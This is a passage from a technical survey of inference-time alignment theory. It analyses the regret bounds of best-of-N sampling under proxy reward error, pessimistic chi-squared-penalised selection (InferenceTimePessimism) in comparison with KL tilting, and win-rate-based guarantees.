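Suppose a prompt has one such response and the proxy reward is 0.5 for every response. The rare response might really be worth $0.5+\varepsilon\sqrt C$ or $0.5-\varepsilon\sqrt C$, while all the others are worth exactly 0.5. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, however many samples an algorithm draws, so it returns the rare response with the same probability $q$. If the rare response is worth more than 0.5, the algorithm's expected reward is $(1-q)\varepsilon\sqrt C$ below that of a comparator that always returns it. If it is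 worth less, the algorithm's expected reward is $q\varepsilon\sqrt C$ below that of a comparator that never returns it. One of these losses is at least $\tfrac12\varepsilon\sqrt C$.

Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for every reference policy. Take any algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate model, and any $C$ between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient that a comparator can have. There is then a true reward, a proxy with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$, and a comparator $\pi^*$ with coverage coefficient at most $C$ for which

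$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $J$ is average true reward and $\hat\pi$ is the algorithm's output policy.

Their proof also starts from a constant proxy reward, so the output policy cannot depend on the true reward. If the output policy is far from the reference policy, the proof uses the reference policy as the comparator and sets the true reward low on the responses that the algorithm favours. If the output policy is close to the reference policy, the proof uses a comparator that is farther away and sets the true reward high on the responses that this comparator favours. An algorithm can thus do worse than the comparator by relying on high proxy scores too much or too little.

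The best regret any algorithm can guarantee is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon$ for fixed $C$. A selection rule with a chi-squared penalty achieves this rate, so the lower bound is a fair benchmark for best-of-N.

### The guarantee for best-of-N

Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. Huang and colleagues proved that, once $N$ exceeds a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

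$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the loss from not finding a good enough response, and the second is the loss from choosing a response because its score is wrong.

The proof gets the first term by comparing best-of-N with an imaginary procedure that has access to the comparator's probabilities. This procedure goes through the same $N$ responses, accepts each one with probability $\min\{1, \pi^*(y)/(M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))\}$, and returns the first one it accepts. It cannot reproduce the part of the comparator that exceeds $M$ times the reference policy, and the size of that part is the $\mathcal E_M$ divergence. Because the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ averages $C$, at most a fraction $C/M$ of the comparator's probability is on responses with a ratio above $M$, so the divergence is at most $C/M$. The procedure may also accept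 nothing, but this becomes exponentially unlikely when $N$ is several times $M$. Setting $M$ to $N$ divided by a logarithm keeps the total shortfall near $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)/N$, in units of $R_{\max}$.

Best-of-N doesn't know the comparator's probabilities. But from any given batch it takes the response with the highest proxy reward, so it does at least as well as the imaginary procedure by that measure. The remaining step is to convert proxy reward into true reward. For any policy $\pi$ with coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

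$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big|\hat r-r^*\big|=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\big|\hat r-r^*\big|\right]\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A policy's coverage coefficient therefore limits how much larger the proxy's average error can be on that policy's responses than on the reference policy's. For the imaginary procedure, the conversion adds regret of roughly $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the same order as the unavoidable regret. Best-of-N returns no response more than $N$ times as often as the reference policy does, so its coverage coefficient is at most $N$. The conversion then adds at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, which is the second term.

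The two terms are equal when $N$ is about $\big(R_{\max}C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)^{2/3}$, and the bound becomes

$$\big(R_{\max}\,C\,\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)\big)^{1/3}.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the best-of-N guarantee shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the optimal regret shrinks like $\varepsilon$. Halving the optimal regret therefore requires cutting the reward model's mean squared error to a quarter of its value, while halving the best-of-N guarantee requires cutting it to an eighth.

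### One setting with two jobs

The rate is slower because, in plain best-of-N, $N$ sets the number of candidates and is also the only limit on how far the output drifts from the reference policy. A wider search therefore always brings more drift. Soft best-of-N avoids this with its separate temperature.

The coverage coefficient of the best-of-N policy itself measures this drift. When responses do not repeat, the ratio between best-of-N and the reference policy at rank $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$. The coverage coefficient is the average of this ratio under best-of-N, or equivalently the average of its square under the reference policy:

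$$C^{\pi_N}=\int_0^1\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)^2\,du=\frac{N^2}{2N-1}\approx\frac N2.$$

This is also the maximum when responses repeat, by Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence. In the three-response example, the exact value at $N=17$ is 7.6 instead of 8.8, and it cannot exceed 100 because the flawed response has probability 0.01.

| $N$ | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible average error |
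|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 5.3 | $2.3\,\varepsilon$ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 50.3 | $7.1\,\varepsilon$ |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 500.3 | $22.4\,\varepsilon$ |

Between $N=10$ and $N=1000$, the KL divergence grows about fourfold and the coverage coefficient about 95-fold. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a response that best-of-N returns a thousand times as often as the base model adds little to it, but can add a great deal to the average error. The last column is the square root of the coverage coefficient times $\varepsilon$, and the average error reaches this value if the proxy's errors are largest on the responses that best-of-N favours most. Best-of-N can therefore trade off reward against KL divergence almost optimally and still lose a lot of true reward.

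### Why no choice of N closes the gap

A bound of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ alone does not prove that best-of-N is suboptimal, since a better proof might give a better bound. Huang and colleagues ruled out a better bound, up to logarithmic factors, by constructing problems on which best-of-N performs as badly as the existing one allows.

They showed the harm from a large $N$ with an example that has three possible responses. The good response has true reward 1 and reference probability $1/C$, where $C$ can be as small as 2. The bad response has true reward $1-\Delta$, with $\Delta=\min\{1,\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}\}$, and reference probability $1/(2N)$. A worthless response takes up the remaining probability. The reward model gives the bad response a proxy reward of 1 and the good response slightly less. The error on the bad response adds $\Delta^2/(2N)$ to the mean squared error. This term is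 at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, so the reward model still counts as accurate. A batch of $N$ contains the bad response with probability at least $1-e^{-1/2}$, about 39%, and best-of-N then always returns it. The regret is therefore at least about $0.39\,\Delta$. With $N=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bad response has true reward 0.5 and appears once in 200 draws on average, and best-of-N has an expected regret of at least about 0.2.

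A small $N$ fails for a different reason, and showing this requires an infinite list of responses. The reference policy gives response $i$ with probability $3/4^i$. The comparator gives it with probability $1/2^i$ up to some large index $I$, and after that with $2^I$ times its reference probability. The ratio of comparator to reference probability therefore grows as responses get rarer, until it levels off at $2^I$. With $I=20$, the largest ratio is about a million, but the average under the comparator is only about 7.7, because the comparator rarely gives the responses with huge ratios.

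Now suppose the first $k$ responses are worthless and all later ones have a true reward of about 0.5. The comparator produces a later response with probability $2^{-k}$, and the reference policy does so with probability $4^{-k}$. A batch of $N=2^k/2$ draws contains a later response with probability at most $N\,4^{-k}$, half the comparator's probability. Every selection rule therefore has a regret of at least about $1/(8N)$, even with a perfect reward model.

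Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of loss within this family of distributions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N's regret is at least $1/N$ when $N$ is below $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ and at least $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ when $N$ is above it. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, both bounds equal 0.01 when $N=100$. That is ten times $\varepsilon$, while the best algorithm achieves regret of order $\varepsilon$ on such problems.

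For every $N$ there is a problem on which best-of-N has this regret, but the problem changes with $N$. The theorem therefore shows that no rule for setting $N$ from $C$ and $\varepsilon$ alone can guarantee the optimal rate. It does not give a single prompt on which every $N$ fails, and a developer who could tune $N$ for each prompt might do better. That would require knowing the $N$ at which true reward starts to fall on each prompt, which Huang and colleagues doubt is possible in practice.

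### Uniform coverage

Best-of-N does reach the optimal rate in $\varepsilon$ when the uniform coverage coefficient $C_\infty$ is small. No ratio then exceeds $C_\infty$, so the imaginary procedure can use $M=C_\infty$ and lose nothing to the cut-off. The only remaining risk is that it accepts no response, and that risk falls exponentially. For $N\ge C_\infty$, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

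$$R_{\max}\,e^{-N/C_\infty}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $N$ near $C_\infty\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, this is of order

$$\sqrt{C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}.$$

The search now needs only a logarithmic factor more samples than $C_\infty$, so it ends before the errors have accumulated.

The three-response example belongs to this class, since both of its coefficients are 11.1. With all constants set to one, the rule for uniform coverage gives $N=25$, where the average true reward is 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.76. The general rule gives $N=39$, where the average is 0.67.

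The condition is much harder to meet for long, open-ended text. In the infinite construction with $I=20$, the uniform coefficient is about a million, so following the theorem would require drawing several million samples. Unless the reward is binary, Sriraman and Block consider bounded ratios unlikely for any reasonable comparator as models write longer responses.

### Why binary rewards are the favourable case

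Suppose the reward is binary, 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and the reference policy is correct with probability $p$. A natural comparator returns only correct responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy. It multiplies the probability of each correct response by $1/p$, so the ratio is $1/p$ for every response it returns. The average and largest ratios are therefore equal, and $C=C_\infty=1/p$. For a problem that the model solves a tenth of the time, both are 10.

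This works because all correct responses are worth the same. The comparator scores no higher by preferring a rare correct response to a common one, whereas with graded quality the best responses may be far rarer than the good ones. Huang and colleagues suggest this is one reason best-of-N often came close to the performance of their own rule in experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They expect a larger difference when evaluation covers the proof as well as the final answer. That would require grading the proof on a scale, because a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole response is still binary, though $p$ would be smaller.

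The favourable theorem still requires a well-chosen $N$. The three-response construction for large $N$ also has equal coverage coefficients, yet best-of-N fails on it. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for algorithms that submit $k$ responses and are judged only by the best one. They assumed a unique best response $y^*$, so both coefficients equal $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)$. On the hardest problems, the regret of best-of-N is at least of order $\min\{1,\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2/k}\}$. Submitting more responses helps, but best-of-N is not scaling-monotonic, because its worst-case regret rises to constant order as $N$ grows with $k$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed.

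*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the same failure through the distribution of scores. Best-of-N answers correctly only if the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. Drawing a second sample helps if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For large $N$, the result depends on which group more often produces extremely high scores, and the average scores hardly matter.

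Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong responses. The highest of many scores is roughly the mean plus $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up when $\sqrt{2\log N}$ is about as large as the gap between the means divided by the gap between the standard deviations. This happens at a sample size $N^\star$ with

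$$\log N^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Yano and colleagues present $N^\star$ as a rough scale, not the exact best $N$. It is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. With a gap of 1 between the means and $\sigma_c=1$, $N^\star$ is about 7 if $\sigma_w=1.5$ and about 270,000 if $\sigma_w=1.2$. So even if two reward models give the same average scores, the decline could start almost at once for one and beyond any realistic budget for the other.

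### What the error measure leaves out

This sensitivity points to a weakness in the regret bounds, which summarise the reward model by its mean squared error. Suppose, in the three-response example, that the flawed response's proxy reward is 0, which is correct, and the mediocre response's is raised from 0.5 to about 0.605. The mean squared error is still 0.0109, but the good response now has the highest score, so best-of-N improves with every extra sample and its true reward approaches 1. The theorem's guarantee is the same for both reward models because it must hold for the worse one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be conservative.

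The bound is loose even in the original example. The term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ exceeds 1, the largest possible reward, from $N=92$ onwards, so the bound gives no information there, although best-of-N still earns about 0.40 at $N=92$. Aminian and colleagues derived a bound that stays finite as $N$ grows, but it depends on the proxy's largest error on any response. That error is 1 in the example, so their bound does not help there either. The largest error is also hard to estimate from ordinary evaluation data, which may not include the worst response.

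Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, object that the coverage coefficient of the ideal comparator dominates such bounds and hides the effect of the scores. Their bound has separate terms for the gain in proxy reward, the reference policy's coverage of the best policy, and the error caused by drift. The drift term is $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the selecting policy's own coverage coefficient, as in the conversion step for best-of-N. They argue that hard selection is worth the risk when high scores are very rare, and that a more cautious rule is better when many responses score near the maximum. Their bound is better suited to comparing selection rules than to guaranteeing a small regret, since it can remain well above zero even when the reward model is perfect and the policy has no regret.

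## Pessimistic selection with a chi-squared penalty

In best-of-N, the number of samples also determines how far the output drifts from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism algorithm limits this drift with a separate parameter, $\beta$, so extra samples only help it follow its intended policy more closely. With the right $\beta$, its regret is of the best possible order, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, even when the uniform coverage coefficient is very large. However, the right $\beta$ depends on two quantities that a developer does not know.

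### The target policy

The algorithm tries to sample from the policy

$$\pi^\chi_\beta(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a threshold, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with a proxy reward at or below $\lambda$ gets probability zero. Above the threshold, the factor that multiplies a response's reference probability grows linearly with its proxy reward. When $\beta$ is small, the threshold is close to the highest proxy reward. Increasing $\beta$ lowers the threshold, eventually far below every proxy reward, and the policy approaches the reference policy.

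In the three-response example, $\beta=0.041$ puts the threshold at 0.5, which is just high enough to exclude the mediocre response. The good response scores 0.4 above the threshold and gets probability $0.09\times0.4/0.041$, or 87.8%. The flawed one scores 0.5 above it and gets the remaining 12.2%. The average true reward is therefore about 0.88, compared with 0.76 for best-of-N at its best $N$.

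This policy is the exact solution of

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac\beta2\big(C^\pi-1\big),$$

where $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi$ itself. The penalty is $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, with the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues include. To see why the formula solves this problem, consider moving a little probability onto a response $y$. This gains $\hat r(x,y)$ per unit of probability and costs $\beta\,\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ in extra penalty. At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every response the policy uses, since otherwise shifting probability from one to another would improve the objective. Setting this common net gain equal to $\lambda$ and solving for $\pi(y\mid x)$ gives the formula. A response with a proxy reward below $\lambda$ is not worth using at all.

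### The algorithm

The threshold depends on the scores of all possible responses, so the algorithm has to estimate it:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the $\hat\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{(\hat r(x,y_i)-\hat\lambda)/\beta,0\}$ average to one over the sample.
3. Draw fresh responses one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by $M=(R_{\max}-\hat\lambda)/\beta$, the largest weight possible, and return the first one accepted.
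4. If $N$ fresh draws bring no acceptance, return one more draw from the reference policy.

The second step is quick once the scores are sorted. If every score were above the threshold, $\hat\lambda$ would be the mean score minus $\beta$. If the lowest score is below that value, the algorithm drops it and recomputes the threshold from the rest, repeating this until no remaining score is below the threshold.

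The third step is rejection sampling, a method that John von Neumann described in 1951. In the example with $\beta=0.041$, it never accepts the mediocre response, accepts the good one 80% of the time and always accepts the flawed one. It accepts about 8% of draws overall, so the algorithm needs about 12 fresh draws on average.

An error in $\hat\lambda$ does limited harm. If the weights average $\alpha$ over the reference policy instead of one, accepted responses follow exactly the policy that the algorithm would have had with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues show that, with about $R_{\max}/\beta$ samples times a logarithmic factor, $\alpha$ is very likely between 0.5 and 1.5. The error is then no worse than setting $\beta$ wrong by up to 50%.

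The sample-and-evaluate model gives algorithms access to the reference policy's probabilities, but this algorithm does not use them. Its weights depend only on the scores, so a developer could run it through a commercial interface that returns only text. Unlike best-of-N, it depends on the scale of the scores, so if they double, $\beta$ must also double to keep the weights the same.

### Why the penalty is pessimistic

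Pessimism is a principle from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. A pessimistic algorithm judges each option by a low estimate of its value, and it lowers the estimate most where the data are least informative. Here, the algorithm takes a policy's proxy reward and subtracts the largest average error that the proxy could have on that policy's responses.

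By the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as in the analysis of best-of-N, that error is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$ for any policy $\pi$. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The square root of a product is at most the average of the two factors, even after multiplying one by $\beta$ and dividing the other by $\beta$. Therefore

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)-\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)-\frac\beta2C^\pi-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

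Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the chi-squared objective. The target policy therefore maximizes this lower bound on true reward for the chosen $\beta$.

KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose a policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales down the rest. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.08, but its coverage coefficient is about 101, so the proxy's average error can be ten times $\varepsilon$.

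### Regret and sample cost

The regret bound for the target policy follows almost at once. The target policy does at least as well as the comparator on the penalised objective, and the comparator's proxy reward is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ below its true reward, where $C$ is the comparator's coverage coefficient. Combining these facts with the last inequality gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^\chi_\beta)\le\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\frac\beta2C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

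The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. They are equal at $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, where the bound becomes $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. This is eight times the lower bound of $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ for every algorithm.

The theorem of Huang and colleagues covers the actual algorithm, including the errors from estimating $\lambda$ and from rejection sampling. If $N$ is at least a constant times $(R_{\max}/\beta)\log(R_{\max}/(\beta\varepsilon))$, the regret has the same three terms up to constant factors. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the number of samples required is about

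$$\frac{\sqrt C\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon},$$

again leaving out logarithms. The cost is proportional to $1/\beta$ because no response's weight can exceed $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. Rejection sampling needs roughly as many draws as the largest weight.

In the example, $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ is about 0.031, which gives a true reward of 0.87, almost the maximum. The regret is 0.13, while the bound for the target policy is 0.70. The bound is larger because, as with best-of-N, it has to hold for much worse reward models with the same mean squared error.

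The algorithm uses more samples than best-of-N does with the best choice of N. For a fixed comparator, the number of samples it needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ for best-of-N. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs 1,000 samples to reach a regret of 0.001, while best-of-N uses 100 samples and reaches a regret of 0.01.

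No algorithm can avoid needing these extra samples. Huang and colleagues proved that for any $N$ up to about $1/\varepsilon$, there is a problem on which every algorithm that uses at most $N$ samples has regret of at least about $1/N$. The proof uses the same infinite list of responses that showed why best-of-N fails when $N$ is small. Reaching regret of order $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon$ samples. This lower bound matches the number of samples the algorithm uses only in its dependence on $\varepsilon$. The problems in the proof have $R_{\max}=1$ and a small coverage coefficient, so the proof does not show whether the factor $\sqrt C$ is necessary.

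### What scaling-monotonic means

For a fixed $\beta$, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large $N$ and does not get worse as $N$ grows. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity, and best-of-N lacks it.

The property applies only to the guarantee. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, an algorithm that starts out better than its bound may get worse as $N$ increases, though never worse than the bound. In the example, a badly chosen $\beta$ of 0.001 raises the threshold to 0.9, and the target policy puts all its probability on the flawed response. With a single sample, the algorithm mostly returns an ordinary draw from the reference policy, and its true reward is above 0.5. As $N$ grows, the algorithm follows its target more closely and the true reward falls to zero. The theorem allows this because the term $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ is 10.9, far more than the largest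 possible regret.

More samples also stop helping once the algorithm samples accurately from its target policy. After that, only a different $\beta$ or a better reward model can improve the result.

### Why a KL penalty does worse

The example suggests that the tilted policy does not solve the same problem, even though it also has a setting separate from the number of samples. For each penalty, the table gives the target policy's probabilities for the good and flawed responses, then the average true reward.

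| $\beta$ | Good, chi-squared | Flawed, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared | True reward, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 81% | 19% | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 0.031 | 87% | 13% | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 0.041 | 88% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 6% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The two penalties differ in strength at the same $\beta$, so the fair comparison is between the best value in each column. The KL-tilted policy peaks at about 0.74, at $\beta\approx0.105$, which is slightly worse than best-of-17.

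The reason is the exponential tilt. The mediocre response is ten times as common as the good one, so the tilt has to favour the good one strongly to compensate. Because the flawed response scores 0.1 higher than the good one, a tilt this strong also favours the flawed response over the good one, by a factor of about 2.6 at the best setting. Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor is 1.25. Hsu and colleagues likewise describe the linear weighting as the more pessimistic strategy.

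The chi-squared penalty came from work on training language models. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, modified direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses $\beta\log z$ as a response's implicit reward, where $z$ is the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. The modified method uses $\beta(z+\log z)$, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL one. In a summarisation test with weak regularization ($\beta=0.005$) and four passes over the data, the modified method won 51.6% of its comparisons with a baseline, while DPO won 0.5% of its own.

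The same paper argues that a KL penalty can miss the optimal rate. In its example, a prompt has a safe response with reward 0.5 that the reference policy gives half the time. Two other responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. One of them has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. A common response with reward 0 makes up the rest. There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case training may mistake the bad one for the good one. The comparator always gives the safe response, so its coverage coefficient is 2. A chi-squared penalty with $\beta$ near $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the regret near $1/\sqrt n$. With a KL penalty, any $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$ boosts the bad response enough to offset its rarity, and the regret does not shrink as $n$ grows.

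A larger $\beta$ avoids this but makes the policy too conservative on other prompts. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt whose best response is better by only about $1/\log n$. A KL penalty strong enough for the first prompt then leaves a regret of order $1/\log n$ on the second.

This proof uses one $\beta$ for both prompts, as training does. When sampling, a developer could set $\beta$ separately for each, but a single prompt can pose both difficulties:

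- Response A has reference probability 0.5 and reward 0.572.
- Response B has almost all of the remaining probability and reward 0.5.
- Response C has probability one in a million, proxy reward 1 and true reward 0.

The proxy is exact for A and B, so $\varepsilon=0.001$. Against a comparator that always gives A, the best KL-tilted policy has regret of about 0.017, mostly because it still gives B a fifth of the time. The chi-squared policy with $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ has regret of about 0.0003. If C becomes rarer and the gap between A and B shrinks with the logarithm of C's rarity, the ratio between the two regrets grows without limit.

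Sampling from the tilted policy can also take a lot of compute. Its largest weight can be close to $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ when high-scoring responses are rare enough. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this value is about 485 million, while the chi-squared weight is at most 21.

This comparison again uses the same $\beta$ for both. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) instead compare the two at equal divergence. They asked how many draws from one distribution are needed to imitate another so closely that no event's probability is off by more than $\delta$. If the chi-squared divergence is $D$, about $D/\delta$ draws are enough. If only the KL divergence is known to be $D$, about $\exp(D/\delta)$ draws are enough, and some pairs of distributions need that many. The analysis of InferenceTimePessimism builds on these results.

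### Choosing beta

Setting $\beta$ to its optimal value, $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, requires knowing the proxy's error on the prompt, $\varepsilon$, and the comparator's coverage coefficient, $C$. The error depends on the true reward, which nobody observes at inference time, and the coverage coefficient depends on how rare the best responses are. Huang and colleagues (2024) say it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from data. A developer who knows only $\varepsilon$ can set $\beta$ proportional to it, but the regret bound then grows with $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$.

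We can estimate $\varepsilon$ from labelled responses, but it is easy to miss rare errors. In the three-response example, a sample of 50 labelled responses would miss the flawed one 61% of the time. The estimated error would then come only from the good response's slightly low score, and the formula would give $\beta\approx0.009$ even with the correct $C$. This does little harm here because the true reward is still 0.80.

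Moderate mistakes in $\beta$ are tolerable in general. Being off by a factor of 2 in either direction raises the bound for the target policy by about 12%, and being off by a factor of 10 roughly triples it. In the example, any $\beta$ between about 0.0064 and 0.063 does better than best-of-N with the best $N$. Setting $\beta$ too small is riskier than setting it too large, because the true reward then falls to zero rather than back towards the reference policy's 0.54.

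Huang and colleagues argue that pessimistic selection is still an improvement even though it requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$, because best-of-N cannot guarantee the optimal rate even when both are known. They suggest setting $N$ as large as the budget allows and tuning only $\beta$. In their experiments, avoiding overoptimization entirely typically required this tuning. Tuning $\beta$ has an advantage over tuning $N$, which changes both the compute used and how cautious the selection is, but it does not provide $\varepsilon$ or $C$ for a new prompt.

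Pessimism also reduces true reward when the reward model's errors are harmless. With the alternative proxy that overrates the mediocre response instead of the flawed one, best-of-N approaches a true reward of 1, while the chi-squared policy with $\beta=0.031$ stays at 0.93. The optimality result is also specific to average reward. Sriraman and Block constructed a problem on which the chi-squared penalty causes additional regret in win rate.

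## The view that best-of-N is optimal when judged by win rate

The case against best-of-N uses average true reward to measure success and mean squared error to measure the quality of the proxy. Sriraman and Block (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) reach the opposite conclusion by replacing both with measures based on comparing pairs of responses. A large $N$ still causes reward hacking, but they propose a simple selection rule that avoids it.

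### Why comparisons instead of scores

Developers fit reward models to people's choices between two responses, and nobody observes true reward as a number. Sriraman and Block therefore doubt that a numerical true reward means much beyond its ranking of responses. Evaluations of open-ended writing often rely on comparisons too. AlpacaEval, for example, reports how often an automatic judge prefers a model's responses to those of a fixed baseline such as GPT-4.

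Squared error is also a poor way to judge a reward model for best-of-N, because it depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-N uses only their order. A reward model can have a very large squared error and still rank everything correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is always optimal for best-of-N. It also shows that the model can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, so the argument for judging by rank applies to selection but not to every use of a reward model.

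If true reward is binary, the choice between the two measures hardly matters, because a policy's win rate against the reference policy rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point increase in its accuracy. The disagreement with Huang and colleagues is about cases where quality is a matter of degree.

### Pairwise error

For a reward function $r$, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $y$ has the higher reward, 0 if $y'$ does, and one half if they tie. The pairwise error of the proxy is

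$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y')-\phi_{r^*}(y,y')\big|.$$

This is the probability that the proxy ranks two ordinary responses in the wrong order, where a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error.

In the three-response example, the proxy ranks the flawed response first when it belongs last, and ranks the other two in the right order. So it misorders two draws exactly when one is flawed and the other is not, which happens with probability $2\times0.01\times0.99=0.0198$. The good response's slightly low score, 0.9 instead of 1, does not affect this probability because it leaves the order unchanged.

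Pairwise error directly relates proxy win rate to true win rate. If a policy returns no response more than $M$ times as often as the reference policy does, each kind of mistaken comparison becomes at most $M$ times as frequent, so the two win rates differ by at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The analysis of average reward used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for this step.

### The guarantee for best-of-N

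Write $W(\pi)$ for a policy's true win rate against the reference policy. The proof of Sriraman and Block shows that, for every comparator $\pi^*$, every $N$ and every $M\ge1$,

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\pi_N)\;\le\;\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+(M+N)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\tfrac12e^{-N/M}.$$

It goes from the comparator's true win rate to that of best-of-N in three parts:

1. Replace the comparator with the closest policy whose probabilities never exceed $M$ times the reference policy's. This changes the win rate by at most $\mathcal E_M$. Then switch from true reward to proxy reward, which costs at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ because of the cap.
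2. Imitate the capped comparator with the same imaginary procedure as in the proof for average reward. The risk that it accepts nothing adds at most $\tfrac12e^{-N/M}$, and best-of-N's proxy win rate is again at least as high as the procedure's.
3. Switch back from proxy reward to true reward for best-of-N itself. It returns no response more than $N$ times as often as the reference policy does, so this costs at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

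Setting $M=N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ shrinks the exponential term to $\tfrac12\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The regret is then roughly $N$ times the pairwise error, plus an $\mathcal E_M$ divergence with $M$ smaller than $N$ by only a logarithmic factor. The first term is the loss from reward hacking, and the second is the loss from responses that $N$ samples are too few to find.

For a comparator with coverage coefficient $C$, the divergence is at most $C/M$. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is therefore about $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+C/N$. It is smallest near $N=\sqrt{C/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$. With $C=4$ and a pairwise error of one in 10,000, the best $N$ is about 200 and the regret is about 0.04.

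A pairwise error of one in 10,000 is very small, though. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on synthetic scores that were noisiest for the worst responses. In one case where quality fell as $N$ grew, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.828, which corresponds to a pairwise error of roughly 0.17. At that error, $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ passes 1 at $N=6$, and the theorem guarantees nothing from there on. The factor $N$ is justified because, at $N=64$, almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, and an average over all pairs contains little information about them.

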